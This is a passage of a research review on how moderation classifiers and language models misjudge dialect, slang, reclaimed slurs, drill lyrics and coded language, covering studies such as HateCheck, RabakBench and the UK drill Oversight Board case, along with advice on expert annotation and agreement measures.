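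Switching from the standard variety to a dialect changed accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points for Aya-23 and 1.6 for Phi-3, against about 8 for NeMo. The small changes for Aya-23 and Phi-3 offer little reassurance, because all three models matched the human ratings only about half the time. Accuracy can also stay nearly the same when false flags and misses change in opposite directions, and Faisal and colleagues do not report the two separately. In addition, the human ratings were for the original sentences, and automatic rewriting may have changed some meanings.

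No study described so far gives a false-flag rate on AAE posts for a general-purpose model, whether old or current.

### Friendly insults and reclaimed slurs

Friends in some communities insult each other for fun, which linguists call mock impoliteness. *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues, 2022) describes how drag queens use it to bond and to build a thick skin against hostility from outsiders. One example is a drag queen's tweet congratulating a friend who had appeared on television: "So proud of this bitch." The friend would recognise this as praise, but a stranger on Twitter might not. Even within the community, a newcomer can mistake such a remark for malice.

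Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. This is partly because Perspective's developers define toxicity as rudeness or disrespect that is likely to make people leave a discussion, and a white nationalist can be racist without being rude. The study compared toxicity scores for accounts with very different content, so it gives no false-flag rate. Its results suggest that a platform that treats toxicity scores as a measure of hatred could remove drag queens before white nationalists.

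*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) measured false flags. The researchers wrote thousands of short English sentences, each clearly hateful or clearly not, and had five people check every one. Eighty-one of the sentences use a reclaimed slur harmlessly. The researchers tested two classifiers built on BERT, an early language model, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The BERT classifiers wrongly flagged 60.5 and 66.7 percent of the reclaimed-slur sentences, Perspective 71.6 percent and SiftNinja 81.5 percent.

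The same four systems correctly classified 98 to 100 percent of harmless sentences with ordinary profanity, such as "I wish someone could get me the fuck out of here", so swearing alone did not trigger the false flags. They caught only 41 to 66 percent of sentences that used a slur hatefully, and none of the four flagged hateful slurs more often than reclaimed ones. This comparison is rough because the two sets of sentences may not contain the same slurs in the same proportions, but the systems do not seem to tell the two uses apart.

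### Telling a model who is speaking

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested whether information about the author helps language models detect harmful speech. They collected tweets containing slurs from users who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and turned them into 109 templates with a gap where the slur had been. They filled each gap with eight slurs for LGBTQ people in turn. Six transgender or non-binary annotators shared the work of judging every post twice, once as if the author belonged to the group the slur targets (an insider) and once as if the author did not (an outsider). The annotators judged 15.5 percent of the posts harmful when the author was assumed to be an insider and 82.4 percent when the author was assumed to be an outsider.

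For most of these posts, the right verdict depends on whether the author is an insider or an outsider. The researchers' definition of harm partly reflected this, since most of its criteria applied only to outsiders. They gave the same definition to three general-purpose models: GPT-3.5, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B. They tested one prompt with no information about the author, a second that included the author's insider or outsider status, and a third that added four worked examples with explanations.

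Dorn and colleagues report precision and recall but not the false-flag rate, which can be estimated as recall × h × (1/precision − 1) / (1 − h), where h is the share of posts that are harmful. For GPT-3.5 without author information, precision was 0.18, recall was 0.97 and h was 0.155, which gives a false-flag rate of about 81 percent. The table shows estimates for posts judged as if an insider had written them, with false-flag rates rounded to the nearest 5 percent.

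| Model | False flags, author not stated | Misses, author not stated | False flags, insider stated plus examples | Misses, insider stated plus examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80% | 3% | 35% | 10% |
| LLaMA-2 | 70% | 10% | 20% | 22% |
| Mistral | 40% | 35% | 10% | 72% |

The first two columns are a slightly unfair test, because the models had to apply a rule about insiders and outsiders without information about which the author was. Naming the author as an insider, without examples, reduced false flags for GPT-3.5 and Mistral, but LLaMA-2 did slightly worse by the same estimate. The examples made a much larger difference, but with them Mistral missed nearly three quarters of the harmful posts.

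The examples could also make a model miss more harmful posts by outsiders. GPT-3.5 missed 36 percent of these posts without author information and 20 percent when told that the author was an outsider. Adding the examples raised the share to 47 percent. LLaMA-2 missed about a fifth with or without the examples.

The estimated false-flag rates are probably higher than the rates for everyday posts, because Dorn and colleagues built their templates from tweets that Detoxify, another toxicity classifier, had already scored as highly toxic. Software tends to misclassify posts of this kind. The models are also old, and even the newer ones in Chance and Chang's 2026 study are well behind those in use in December 2026.

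Without author information, the choice of slur to fill the gap alone explained at least 19 percent of the variation in each model's harm scores, but no more than 5 percent of the variation in the annotators' judgements. This choice affected the models' scores less as the prompts gave more context.

Some posts themselves make the author's identity clear, for example by saying "us" about the group. On 464 such posts, the three models' precision was 0.05 to 0.08 when the prompt did not mention the author, and Dorn and colleagues concluded that the models fail to use these clues effectively. But all the recall figures are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that only 15 of the posts were harmful. With so few to find, even a fairly good model would have low precision.

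The false-flag rate suggests a milder conclusion, that the models did pick up on the clues to some extent. By the same kind of estimate, GPT-3.5 still flagged about 60 percent of the harmless posts whose writers had made clear that they belonged to the group, compared with 80 percent of harmless posts overall. LLaMA-2 flagged about 45 percent instead of 70, and Mistral about 30 instead of 40.

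## Missed harm in slang and regional speech

People tend to notice when a platform removes their post by mistake, and some appeal. A missed threat or insult leaves less of a record, particularly if only the sender and the target understand the words. To count misses, researchers need examples of real harm and labels from people who know the slang, and few studies have had both.

### Children's slang

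In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) collected 100 expressions from games, social media and videos popular with Generation Alpha, people born between 2010 and 2024. Many of the expressions have both a friendly and a hostile use. "Let him cook" can encourage a skilled player or mock someone who is about to lose. "Is it acoustic?" looks like a question about sound, but children use it as an insult that plays on "autistic".

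The researchers asked GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 what each expression meant, how its meaning changed between platforms and what harm it could do. They gave similar tasks to 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators.

| Score (%) | Children | Parents | Moderators | GPT-4 | Claude | Gemini | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 98 | 68 | 72 | 64 | 68 | 62 | 58 |
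| Context | 96 | 42 | 45 | 52 | 56 | 49 | 42 |
| Risk | 92 | 35 | 38 | 38 | 42 | 36 | 33 |

The children's near-perfect scores are partly a result of the study's design. According to 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’*, Mehta was about to start ninth grade and recruited 24 friends to build the dataset. The study scored the models against interpretations that Generation Alpha participants had approved, so the children probably helped decide which answers counted as correct.

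The comparison between the models and the adults is more useful because it suggests that professional moderators understood this slang about as badly as the models did. A platform that replaced those moderators with one of these models might have missed about as much as before. With only 100 expressions, a score near 40 percent has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the study can't show whether the models or the moderators were better at spotting risk.

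The models did better with open hostility. Claude, the highest scorer, recognised 76 percent of direct risks, such as calling someone an "NPC" (a background character in a game). It recognised 49 percent of masked risks and 42 percent of risks from expressions that had turned hostile over time. These three figures don't average to Claude's overall risk score of 42 percent, so the researchers presumably scored them differently.

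None of these scores is a miss rate. The prompts contained only an expression and an instruction to look for possible harm, whereas a moderation model has to determine whether a message breaks a platform's rules. The instruction probably made the task easier, though the missing conversation made it harder. Mehta and Giunchiglia also report a false-positive rate 23 percent higher for expressions common in minority communities, but none of the prompts they describe required a verdict that could be a false positive.

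GPT-4, released in 2023, and Llama 3, released in 2024, are also several generations behind the models in use in December 2026. The training data for newer models probably includes plenty about "let him cook", if only from news articles about this study. Those models may still miss slang that children started using last month.

Information about the people involved may also help models detect harm. In *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025), GPT-4o and GLM-4 showed more promise at detecting language that young people find toxic when researchers supplied details such as age, gender and the source of the remark.

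### Singlish and three other languages

The largest test of guard models on a regional variety comes from Singapore. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RabakBench, a benchmark named after a Singlish word for "extreme". Three language models labelled its 1,341 Singlish texts by majority vote, and GPT-4o mini translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The researchers tested five commercial services and eight open models on the texts. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for eight of these 13 systems.

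| System | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 | 21.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 | 51.4 |
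| DuoGuard 0.5B | 42.3 | 58.2 | 36.2 | 43.5 | 45.0 |
| Perspective | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 | 28.4 |

Chua and colleagues point out that WildGuard averaged 86.1 percent on standard English benchmarks and only 47.3 percent on RabakBench. It scored 78.9 percent on Singlish, about 7 points below its standard English average, but fell short of that average by about 17 points in Chinese, 47 in Malay and 84 in Tamil. Malay and Tamil therefore account for 84 percent of the total shortfall, and Singlish for less than 5 percent. WildGuard's main problem was that it could barely moderate Tamil at all, rather than that it misread a local variety of English.

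The translations add uncertainty. Llama Guard 4 did better in Tamil than in Singlish, perhaps because translation turned slang into plainer words or because the model flags Tamil text more readily. *LionGuard 2* (2025) offers a partial check with 391 cases that native speakers wrote in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety classified 72.6 percent of them correctly.

RabakBench is also harder to moderate than everyday Singlish. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 293 of its texts (21.8 percent) to make five existing filters miss harm or flag something harmless. Four of those filters (OpenAI Moderation, AWS Bedrock Guardrails, Azure and Llama Guard 3) were later among the 13 systems tested, which puts them at a disadvantage. Scores on the other 1,048 texts, which came from local web forums either directly or through templates, would be a better guide to ordinary use.

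Some of the gaps between systems come from their rules. Perspective has no category for sexual content, self-harm or "misconduct", which was the most common kind of harm in RabakBench. It could lose points for allowing a question about how to record someone secretly, even if it interpreted every word correctly. gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy its user writes, and Chua and colleagues gave it RabakBench's categories. Part of its 44-point lead over Perspective in Singlish must come from having those categories.

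A standard English version of the same texts would have helped separate these causes. If Perspective had also scored about 38 percent on that version, Singlish would not be the problem.

### What the F1 scores hide

In RabakBench, 76.6 percent of the texts are unsafe. A filter that flagged every text would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.766, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.766 × 1 / (0.766 + 1) = 0.867, or 86.7 percent. Such a filter would be useless, with a false-flag rate of 100 percent, yet its F1 would be higher than that of all 13 systems on Singlish.

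Chua and colleagues report F1 without miss rates or false-flag rates, but limits for both can be calculated. Recall equals F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1), and a system's precision on these texts should lie between 0.766, which random flagging would achieve, and 1. For Perspective's Singlish score, this gives a recall of 23 to 25 percent, so Perspective missed about three quarters of the harmful texts. The same calculation gives a miss rate of 57 to 62 percent for Llama Guard 3. These miss rates are high, even if mismatched rules explain some of the misses.

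For the best systems, the limits are too wide to be very useful. The Singlish score of gpt-oss-safeguard would fit a system that misses 31 percent of the harmful texts and never flags a harmless one, or one that misses 12 percent and flags 88 percent of the harmless texts. False flags did occur, since Chua and colleagues report that most of the guard models flagged "jump down MRT track", a common Singlish way of expressing frustration, as self-harm.

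Harm is much rarer in most real text than in RabakBench. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) assembled 18,134 Taiwanese prompts, of which 7.18 percent were unsafe. That share is similar to the one in real conversations with chatbots. Suppose a system catches 80 percent of harmful texts and wrongly flags half of the harmless ones. Its F1 would be about 82 percent on RabakBench, but about 19 percent on texts of which 7.18 percent are harmful.

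According to Chu and colleagues, Taiwanese political terms, local internet slang and sentences that mix Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien are major reasons existing guard models miss harmful content. Even ordinary words can vary in meaning by region. *Xífù* commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking regions, so a model that supports Mandarin may still misread a Taiwanese post.

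Their dataset probably understates the problem with coded terms. The researchers used Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service to choose which prompts people should check, and took their harmless examples from prompts that had scored low. If both services missed a coded threat, it could have ended up among the harmless examples, and a guard model would be marked correct for passing it. A language model without safety restrictions produced nearly half of the unsafe prompts by rewriting harmless ones. People checked the results, but the model's Taiwanese slang may differ from what Taiwanese people write.

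### Changes of grammar and mixed languages

In *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) tested 16 disinformation detection systems on 50 English dialects, including Appalachian, Jamaican and Singaporean English. They took true and false claims from nine collections and used software to rewrite them according to grammar rules that linguists have documented for each dialect. For example, "will join forces" became "finna join forces".

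On human-written text, nearly all the detectors trained only on standard English lost between 1.4 and 3.6 percent F1 when the dialect changed. One detector, pretrained on tweets about Covid-19, improved by 11.4 percent, which the researchers attributed to a mismatch between those tweets and the news articles in the test. AI-written text caused no comparable loss.

Misses account for only part of this modest loss. Lucas and colleagues analysed 31,189 errors caused by the change of dialect and found that 27,020 were false flags and 4,169 were misses. The balance varied with the training data and the type of text, but overall, dialect grammar led the detectors to flag true claims as false much more often than it led them to miss false ones.

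The results provide little evidence about slang. A false claim that cold weather causes flu is still recognisable when its grammar changes, because the words "cold weather" and "flu" remain, but slang often replaces the word that makes a sentence harmful. Disinformation is also an unusual violation because whether a claim is false depends on facts outside the text, while whether something is a threat or an insult depends on what the words mean to the people involved. As Lucas and colleagues acknowledge, there is no dataset of disinformation that people originally wrote in non-standard dialects, so nobody can yet check the findings against natural examples.

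Six of the 16 systems were general-purpose models used zero-shot, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They did much worse than the detectors trained for the task, but some of the figures are hard to believe. Mistral 7B supposedly had an F1 of 78.3 percent on dialect text and also missed 99.3 percent of the disinformation in it. Those two figures can't describe the same test, because the F1 here is an average of the scores for true and false items, and a model that missed nearly all the false ones could not average more than about 51 percent.

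Unfamiliar language can even reduce misses. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) paired 3,017 English posts with automatically generated versions that mixed Tamil and English, which they partly checked by hand. They fine-tuned mBERT, a small and fairly old multilingual model, on English posts to detect hate speech. Their system allowed posts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.8 and sent the rest to human review.

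When the posts switched from English to the mixture, the share of hateful posts that the system allowed fell from 4.0 to 1.1 percent. The false-flag rate rose from 6.9 to 10.4 percent, and the share of posts sent to review more than doubled, from 13.8 to 29.7 percent. The very low first threshold probably explains much of this. Only posts that the model scored as almost certainly harmless could pass, and fewer posts met that standard when the wording was unfamiliar. With a single threshold at 0.5, the same drop in confidence might have increased misses instead.

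The low miss rate also depends on the reviewers. A hateful post that goes to review doesn't count as a miss in this study, but a reviewer who can't read Tamil may still miss it.

### Coded language on Roblox, Douyin and Kwai

Two studies from 2026 looked for harmful content on platforms that children use. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Brown and colleagues (2026) recorded about 2 million chat messages from four games on Roblox, an online gaming platform. Roblox masks parts of messages before other players see them, so any harm still visible in the recordings had got past its filter. The researchers found grooming, harassment, threats and sexual content, often expressed through euphemism or innuendo. In some conversations, each message looked ordinary and the danger was clear only from the sequence.

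The recordings can't give a miss rate for Roblox's filter, because nobody could read the text it had masked and count what it caught. Kaushik and colleagues also tested four open general-purpose models on 1,967 conversations, most of them 50 messages long. Two annotators had labelled 287 of the conversations unsafe. Each model was tested with and without worked examples in the prompt. The false-flag rates below are estimates from the reported precision and recall.

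| Model | Misses, no examples | Misses, with examples | False flags, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 27% | 29% | 26% |
| Llama 4 | 18% | 40% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 14% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 60% | 58% | 13% |

The researchers chose gpt-oss-120b with examples in the prompt as the best compromise. It still missed more than a quarter of the unsafe conversations, and about two thirds of the conversations it flagged were safe. Adding examples to the prompt also changed other models' miss rates substantially, cutting Mistral's from 54 to 14 percent but more than doubling Llama 4's. Neither model can have learned or forgotten much slang from a few examples, so these changes probably reflect how readily each model flagged anything at all. The examples came from the same labelled conversations, which may have slightly inflated the results with examples.

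The prompt defined "unsafe" very broadly, listing "talking about gay, lesbian, or any kind of sexuality" among the clear signs of unsafe behaviour, along with mild swearing such as "damn". A model following these instructions would flag a teenager for mentioning a girlfriend's or boyfriend's sexuality. Kaushik and colleagues also admit that the annotators may not have recognised all the expressions that young players use. Some of the 1,680 conversations the annotators labelled safe could therefore contain coded harm, and the true miss rates could be higher than those in the table.

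Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, studied videos that feature or target teenagers on Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese short-video platforms. They labelled 1,755 harmful videos by hand and found that 11 percent used euphemism, irony or a misleadingly positive description to disguise the harm. They tested several models on a held-out tenth of these videos and an equal number of harmless ones. The models could use the title, the speech, any text on screen and, in most cases, the pictures.

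GPT-4-Turbo missed 83 percent of the harmful videos and Claude Opus 4.1 missed 69 percent. Qwen-VL-MAX, which received 128 examples, missed 24 percent. A much smaller Qwen model missed 8 percent after the researchers fine-tuned it on their own labelled videos. It wrongly flagged 3.4 percent of the harmless videos.

Coded language can explain only a small part of these misses. If the test videos resembled the full set, about 11 in every 100 harmful videos used disguised wording. GPT-4-Turbo missed 83 in every 100, so at least 72 of those had no disguised wording. More likely, the models' standards for what counts as harmful differed from the researchers'. The researchers' categories draw on Chinese regulations and include wasting food and bizarre stunts such as eating off the floor. A general-purpose model could interpret such a video correctly and still not flag it. Fine-tuning would have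 taught the smaller model the researchers' standards as well as any coded terms.

Zhou and colleagues also tracked the videos that the fine-tuned model flagged as harmful in December 2025. A month later, 96 percent of those on Kwai and 83 percent of those on Douyin were still online, and disguised videos were more likely than others to remain. But false alarms make up a larger share of the model's flags in a real feed, where most videos are harmless. If it wrongly flagged 3.4 percent of harmless videos there too, about 5,600 of its 10,268 flagged videos were harmless, and the platforms may have been right to leave many of them up.

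## Defining the categories and collecting expert labels

Some of the errors counted so far, such as those on the Douyin and Kwai videos, may be disagreements about the rule rather than the language. To tell the two apart, a team testing a model on a genre first has to define what counts as a violation in that genre, then find people who understand the speech and can apply the definition to it.

### From one label to graded categories

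The Parental Advisory mark, the best-known content label in music, is either present or absent. It belongs to the RIAA, the American record industry's trade association, whose *Parental Advisory Logo Standards* (2025) describe it as a notice that a recording may contain strong language or depictions of violence, sex or substance abuse. According to the RIAA's *Parental Advisory Label*, the scheme is voluntary, and the artist or record company decides whether to use the mark. The flow chart in the British *Parental Advisory Guidelines* starts with whether the record label thinks the recording contains "parental advisory content". The criteria include whether a significant number of consumers may find the material offensive or unsuitable for children.

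A single "explicit" label on a song is poor data for testing a moderator. A song with a few swear words gets the same label as one that describes sex in detail. An unlabeled song may be clean, or its record company may have decided not to label it. Fell, Cabrio and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Automated Methods to Detect Explicit Content in Song Lyrics*, found that complex models were only slightly better than simple ones at detecting explicit lyrics, and described the task as inherently hard and subjective.

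Newer systems split the label into categories and levels. *LyricLens* separates sexual content, violence, language and substance use, and gives each song one of five ratings modelled on those for films and video games. RabakBench, the Singaporean benchmark, has two levels for most of its categories. Level 1 sexual content is unsuitable for minors and level 2 is unsuitable for all ages, so a platform could restrict level 1 to adults and remove level 2.

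The invented lines below show why sexual meaning and crude wording need separate labels.

| Lyric | Sexual content | Strong language |
|---|---|---|
| "Hold me till the morning comes" | None | No |
| "You know what happens when I lock that door" | Suggestive | No |
| "She climbed on top and we broke the bed" | Explicit | No |
| "I fucked up my driving test" | None | Yes |

A filter that looks for rude words would flag only the last line, which has nothing to do with sex. The guidelines could define "suggestive" as hinting at sex and "explicit" as describing a sexual act, whichever words are used. Annotators would still disagree about a line such as "come taste what I've been cooking". One workable rule is to label it suggestive if the verse allows an innocent reading, and explicit if it allows only a sexual one.

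The guidelines also have to specify whose understanding of a term determines its label. A coded term for a sex act is explicit only to listeners who know it. It seems better to label the meaning that informed listeners hear, and to record separately how widely the term is known. If labels were based on what outsiders understand, a model that missed the meaning would be scored as correct. If the rule exists to protect children, one could argue that a word no child understands does little harm, but children learn slang quickly.

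Annotators also need to know how much text to judge at once. *SAFE* gave a simple classifier short passages around certain keywords instead of whole lyrics, so that long neutral stretches no longer diluted the explicit ones. This raised the classifier's average F1 on 4,104 Spotify tracks from 0.780 to 0.884. But innuendo often contains no keyword, so this method could discard the lines that a test of innuendo needs. Annotators can avoid the problem by labelling one verse at a time with the full song in view.

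### The drill case

The hardest distinction in the violence category is between describing harm and threatening it, especially in drill, a type of rap popular among young Black people in Britain. Drill artists rap in the first person about street conflicts, sometimes between groups that each come from one housing estate, and listeners expect them to boast about violence whether or not the boasts are true.

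In January 2022, an Instagram account with fewer than 1,000 followers posted a 21-second clip of "Secrets Not Safe", a new track by the rapper Chinx (OS). London's Metropolitan Police then asked Meta by email to review all content containing the track. They described gang violence and murders in the city and warned that the track could lead to retaliation. The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) describes what happened next.

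Meta's rules prohibited "veiled" threats, which its internal guidance defined by two signals. The primary signal could be a reference to past violence. The secondary signal was confirmation that the statement could be threatening, for example from local experts or the supposed target. Meta decided that the lyrics referred to a 2017 shooting and hinted at a further response. It accepted the police's view as the secondary signal and removed the clip.

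The account's owner appealed. Because of a mistake at Meta, the appeal went to an ordinary reviewer, who did not have the police information, saw no violation and restored the clip. Eight days later, after a second police request, Meta removed it again. Meta also took down 52 posts containing the track from other accounts, including the rapper's own. It added the clip to a bank of banned material, and software that looks for matches then removed another 112 posts. The removal from the rapper's account put that account over Meta's limit for violations, so Meta disabled it and later deleted it permanently, while the Board's case was still open.

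The Board overturned Meta's decision that November. It agreed that the lyrics referred to a shooting five years earlier but found too little evidence of a present threat. Meta had no report from a target who felt threatened and no example of the rapper's earlier lyrics leading to violence. The Board also thought that Meta should have given more weight to how common boasting is in the genre. Experts told the Board that line-by-line readings of lyrics are notoriously inaccurate as evidence of past crimes or future harm.

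The Board also objected that the police had reported the track and then supplied the context Meta used to judge their report. In the Board's view, Meta should have reached its own conclusion and demanded specific evidence of how the clip could cause harm.

Meta had also misread the slang. It took "mash" to mean cannabis and "bun" to mean high, while the Board's experts read them as "gun" and "shot". The correct reading is more violent than Meta's, yet the Board found no credible threat. A glossary would have corrected Meta's reading of the words, but deciding whether the lyrics were a threat also depended on how much a boast in a drill track reveals about the speaker's intentions. Police who know a great deal about a feud may still have no special insight into how much such a boast reveals.

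The police concern was still reasonable. London had high levels of gun and knife violence, which disproportionately affected Black communities. Officers may know about an ongoing dispute that no music expert could detect from the lyrics, and a threat a platform leaves up could get someone killed. In 2018, a detective superintendent quoted in JOE's *YouTube deletes 30 music videos at request of Met Police* said gangs used the videos to try to outdo each other. The Board noted that the full track had stayed on streaming services without any known violence, but this is weak evidence of safety because retaliation is hard to trace to a song. The Board accepted that reasonable people might disagree about the clip.

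The general evidence about drill and violence is also inconclusive. Meta cited a report that linked about a quarter of London's gang murders to drill, but later acknowledged criticism of the report, including an open letter whose 49 signatories accused it of confusing correlation with causation.

Between June 2021 and May 2022, the police sent 992 such requests to social media and streaming companies, all about drill, and 879 led to removals. The police had first told the Board that there were 286 requests and 255 removals, but corrected the figures in January 2023. By EFF's count, the force referred 510 music videos to YouTube in 2021. DJ Mag's *Police are taking down more UK drill and rap videos than ever* reports 1,825 requests in 2022, of which 1,636 succeeded.

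A success rate of about 90 percent could mean that the police chose their cases well or that platforms usually defer to them. A company that uses its past removals as training labels teaches the model whatever mixture of knowledge and deference produced them. Anyone building a dataset should therefore mark the labels that rest on police reports and have an annotator who knows the genre judge the lyrics separately.

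### Who counts as an expert

Each kind of expert annotator has gaps in their knowledge or judgement. A community member may know what a phrase means in their neighbourhood this year, but have little idea how people talk in the next town. They may also know the people involved and want to protect them or fear them. A linguist can explain an unfamiliar construction and look up a word's history, but may be years behind on slang. Someone who has studied drill will recognise a stock boast, and may therefore mistake a rare serious threat for one. A 13-year-old may understand a classmate's insult better than any adult, but not see why a friendly stranger's questions are dangerous. Projects also should not show certain material to annotators that young.

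In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2022) compared how community experts and trained outsiders labelled tweets. They collected 1,851 tweets with images from the online network of a young Chicago gang member who died in 2014. A local violence-prevention organisation found two African American experts, a community member and an outreach worker, who knew the area's language and gangs. Two graduate students in social work, one African American and one white, labelled the same tweets. The students had first studied the area's gang rivalries, spent a week observing Twitter users from the collection and labelled 100 practice posts.

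The experts labelled 13.4 and 20.3 percent of the tweets as aggressive, and the students labelled 2.9 and 4.8 percent. In about 95 percent of the disagreements between the two groups about aggression, it was the experts who saw it. Many of these disagreements involved hand gestures. The experts knew that "throwing up" a gang's sign shows allegiance and "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect. Neither student treated gestures as a sign of aggression, so the students didn't noticeably disagree with each other about them, and hiring ten more students would probably not have exposed what they were missing.

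In other cases the students saw more harm than the experts. When the groups disagreed about whether to label a tweet that showed a joint as substance use, the students had nearly always applied the label. The students also had trouble interpreting "asl", which these users used to mean "as hell".

The experts' higher count for aggression does not prove that they were right each time. Patton and colleagues point out that missing a threat could have lethal consequences for people the experts knew, so the experts may have chosen the aggression label when they were unsure. The students may have done the opposite to avoid stereotyping young Black people. The experts also worked without a definition of aggression, because the researchers wanted to learn how the community understood it. This may partly explain why one expert applied the label 50% more often than the other. Both also admitted that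 they sometimes chose the wrong label by mistake. Even so, the experts mostly found threats that outsiders had missed. This is evidence against the idea that community members will mainly identify harmless posts that outsiders wrongly find suspicious, and it lends some support to the police's worry about coded threats.

Annotators' beliefs also affect their labels, though less for dialect than people often suggest. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 American online workers rate five anti-Black posts, five posts in AAE and five posts containing swearing, and answer questions about their beliefs. Workers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. For the AAE posts, the correlation between the same scale and ratings of racism was only 0.09, and no belief was significantly linked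 to finding those posts offensive. Squaring the correlations shows that scores on the scale account for about a third of the variation in racism ratings for the anti-Black posts and less than 1 percent for the AAE posts.

In a second study, 173 workers rated 571 posts, some with slurs or swearing. Conservative workers found the AAE posts slightly more offensive and more racist than other workers did. The gap was widest for posts containing the N-word variant ending in "-a".

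In the first study, Black and white workers showed no clear difference in how offensive they found the AAE posts. That comparison was by race, not by whether workers spoke AAE, so we can learn little from it about the value of knowing the dialect. But it suggests that recruiting people of a certain race isn't enough to make a project's labels expert. Instructions may matter more, since telling workers a tweet's dialect lowered their ratings in the 2019 experiment described earlier.

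### What young people find toxic

*Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* looked for remarks that adults consider harmless but young people do not. The researchers recruited 66 Chinese people aged 13 to 21, though only five were under 16. The participants submitted toxic remarks they had received online, and the researchers kept 1,794 that they themselves, as adults, found harmless. Each participant also judged 300 texts that adults had already labelled harmless in public datasets. They found 3,298 of these toxic, about one in six if everyone finished the task.

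The study's design makes the generation gap look larger than it is. The study collected only texts that young people found toxic and adults did not. Each text from the public datasets also seems to have had only one young judge. Two adults would disagree about some of these texts too, so part of the gap is probably ordinary variation between people. The participants rated 60 percent of the remarks as low risk, meaning uncomfortable but unlikely to cause harm.

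The researchers also report that young people are more tolerant of remarks from friends and family than from strangers. This is plausible but hard to reconcile with the method. All the harmless remarks in the comparison came from the public datasets, where the researchers had recorded every speaker as a stranger, so the comparison contained no harmless remarks from friends or family. Among remarks that participants found toxic, they tended to rate those from family members as riskier, and this finding is better supported. Older participants and young women were also more likely to call a remark toxic, so a panel of teenage boys would represent young people's views poorly.

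### A procedure for labelling

In *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) labelled tweets in 15 African languages. Much of their method would also work for slang or lyrics. They trained native speakers, gave them written guidelines and appointed another native speaker for each language to check quality. The annotators marked each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral, and named the target of each hateful tweet, such as an ethnic group or religion.

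In a pilot, most of the Hausa tweets turned out to be neutral, partly because the search terms have different meanings in different regions. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a fluent speaker from the north could miss an insult that a southerner would notice. For lyrics, a pilot of 50 to 100 verses should reveal similar problems before the team has spent most of its money. The annotators label the verses independently, compare answers, and rewrite any guideline they understood differently.

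To find more harmful tweets in some languages, Muhammad and colleagues first had annotators pick out likely examples. Three more people then labelled each selected tweet, and the original selection counted as a fourth vote. This saves time, but one of the four votes comes from someone whose job was to look for harm, and the harmless tweets in the final set may not resemble ordinary ones.

In the main round, at least two people, preferably three or more, should label each text without seeing the others' answers. If only one expert labels the texts, as in one study of sexual content in reggaeton and trap lyrics, nobody can tell whether the labels reflect the conventions of the genre or that person's taste.

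For Hausa and some other languages, Muhammad and colleagues also asked annotators which words had led them to call a tweet hateful or abusive. Asking what those words mean is also worthwhile. A note on the drill clip might read "'bun' = shot; past event; names a victim; no threat to anyone now". If Meta's team had written "'bun' = high", a second reader could have corrected it before the software removed 112 more posts. Such notes can later become glossary entries.

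The team should keep every original label, even after agreeing on a final one. Muhammad and colleagues released theirs so that others could study the disagreements. When annotators disagree because a word is unfamiliar, the team should consult someone who knows it. Disagreements over a vague rule can be addressed by clarifying the rule. If the text alone doesn't show whether a remark was a joke, the annotators need more context or an "undecidable" label. Some disagreements will remain because people's values differ, and a majority vote would hide them. Sap and colleagues suggest training models to predict the distribution of opinions instead of one supposedly correct answer.

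Expert time is scarce, so it helps to know which tweets outsiders are likely to mislabel. Patton and colleagues trained a simple model to predict where the students' and experts' labels would differ. After about 50 tweets, it reached an F1 of around 0.55, compared with 0.25 for a baseline. A project could use such a model to choose which tweets to send to experts. But the model relied on image features, and predictions from the words alone were much worse, so the method may not work for lyrics.

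### Measuring agreement

Two annotators who both call most texts harmless will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own rate for each label. Suppose two annotators label 100 verses. They agree that 20 are explicit and 65 are not. Only the first annotator calls another 10 explicit, and only the second calls the remaining 5 explicit.

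- Observed agreement is (20 + 65)/100 = 0.85.
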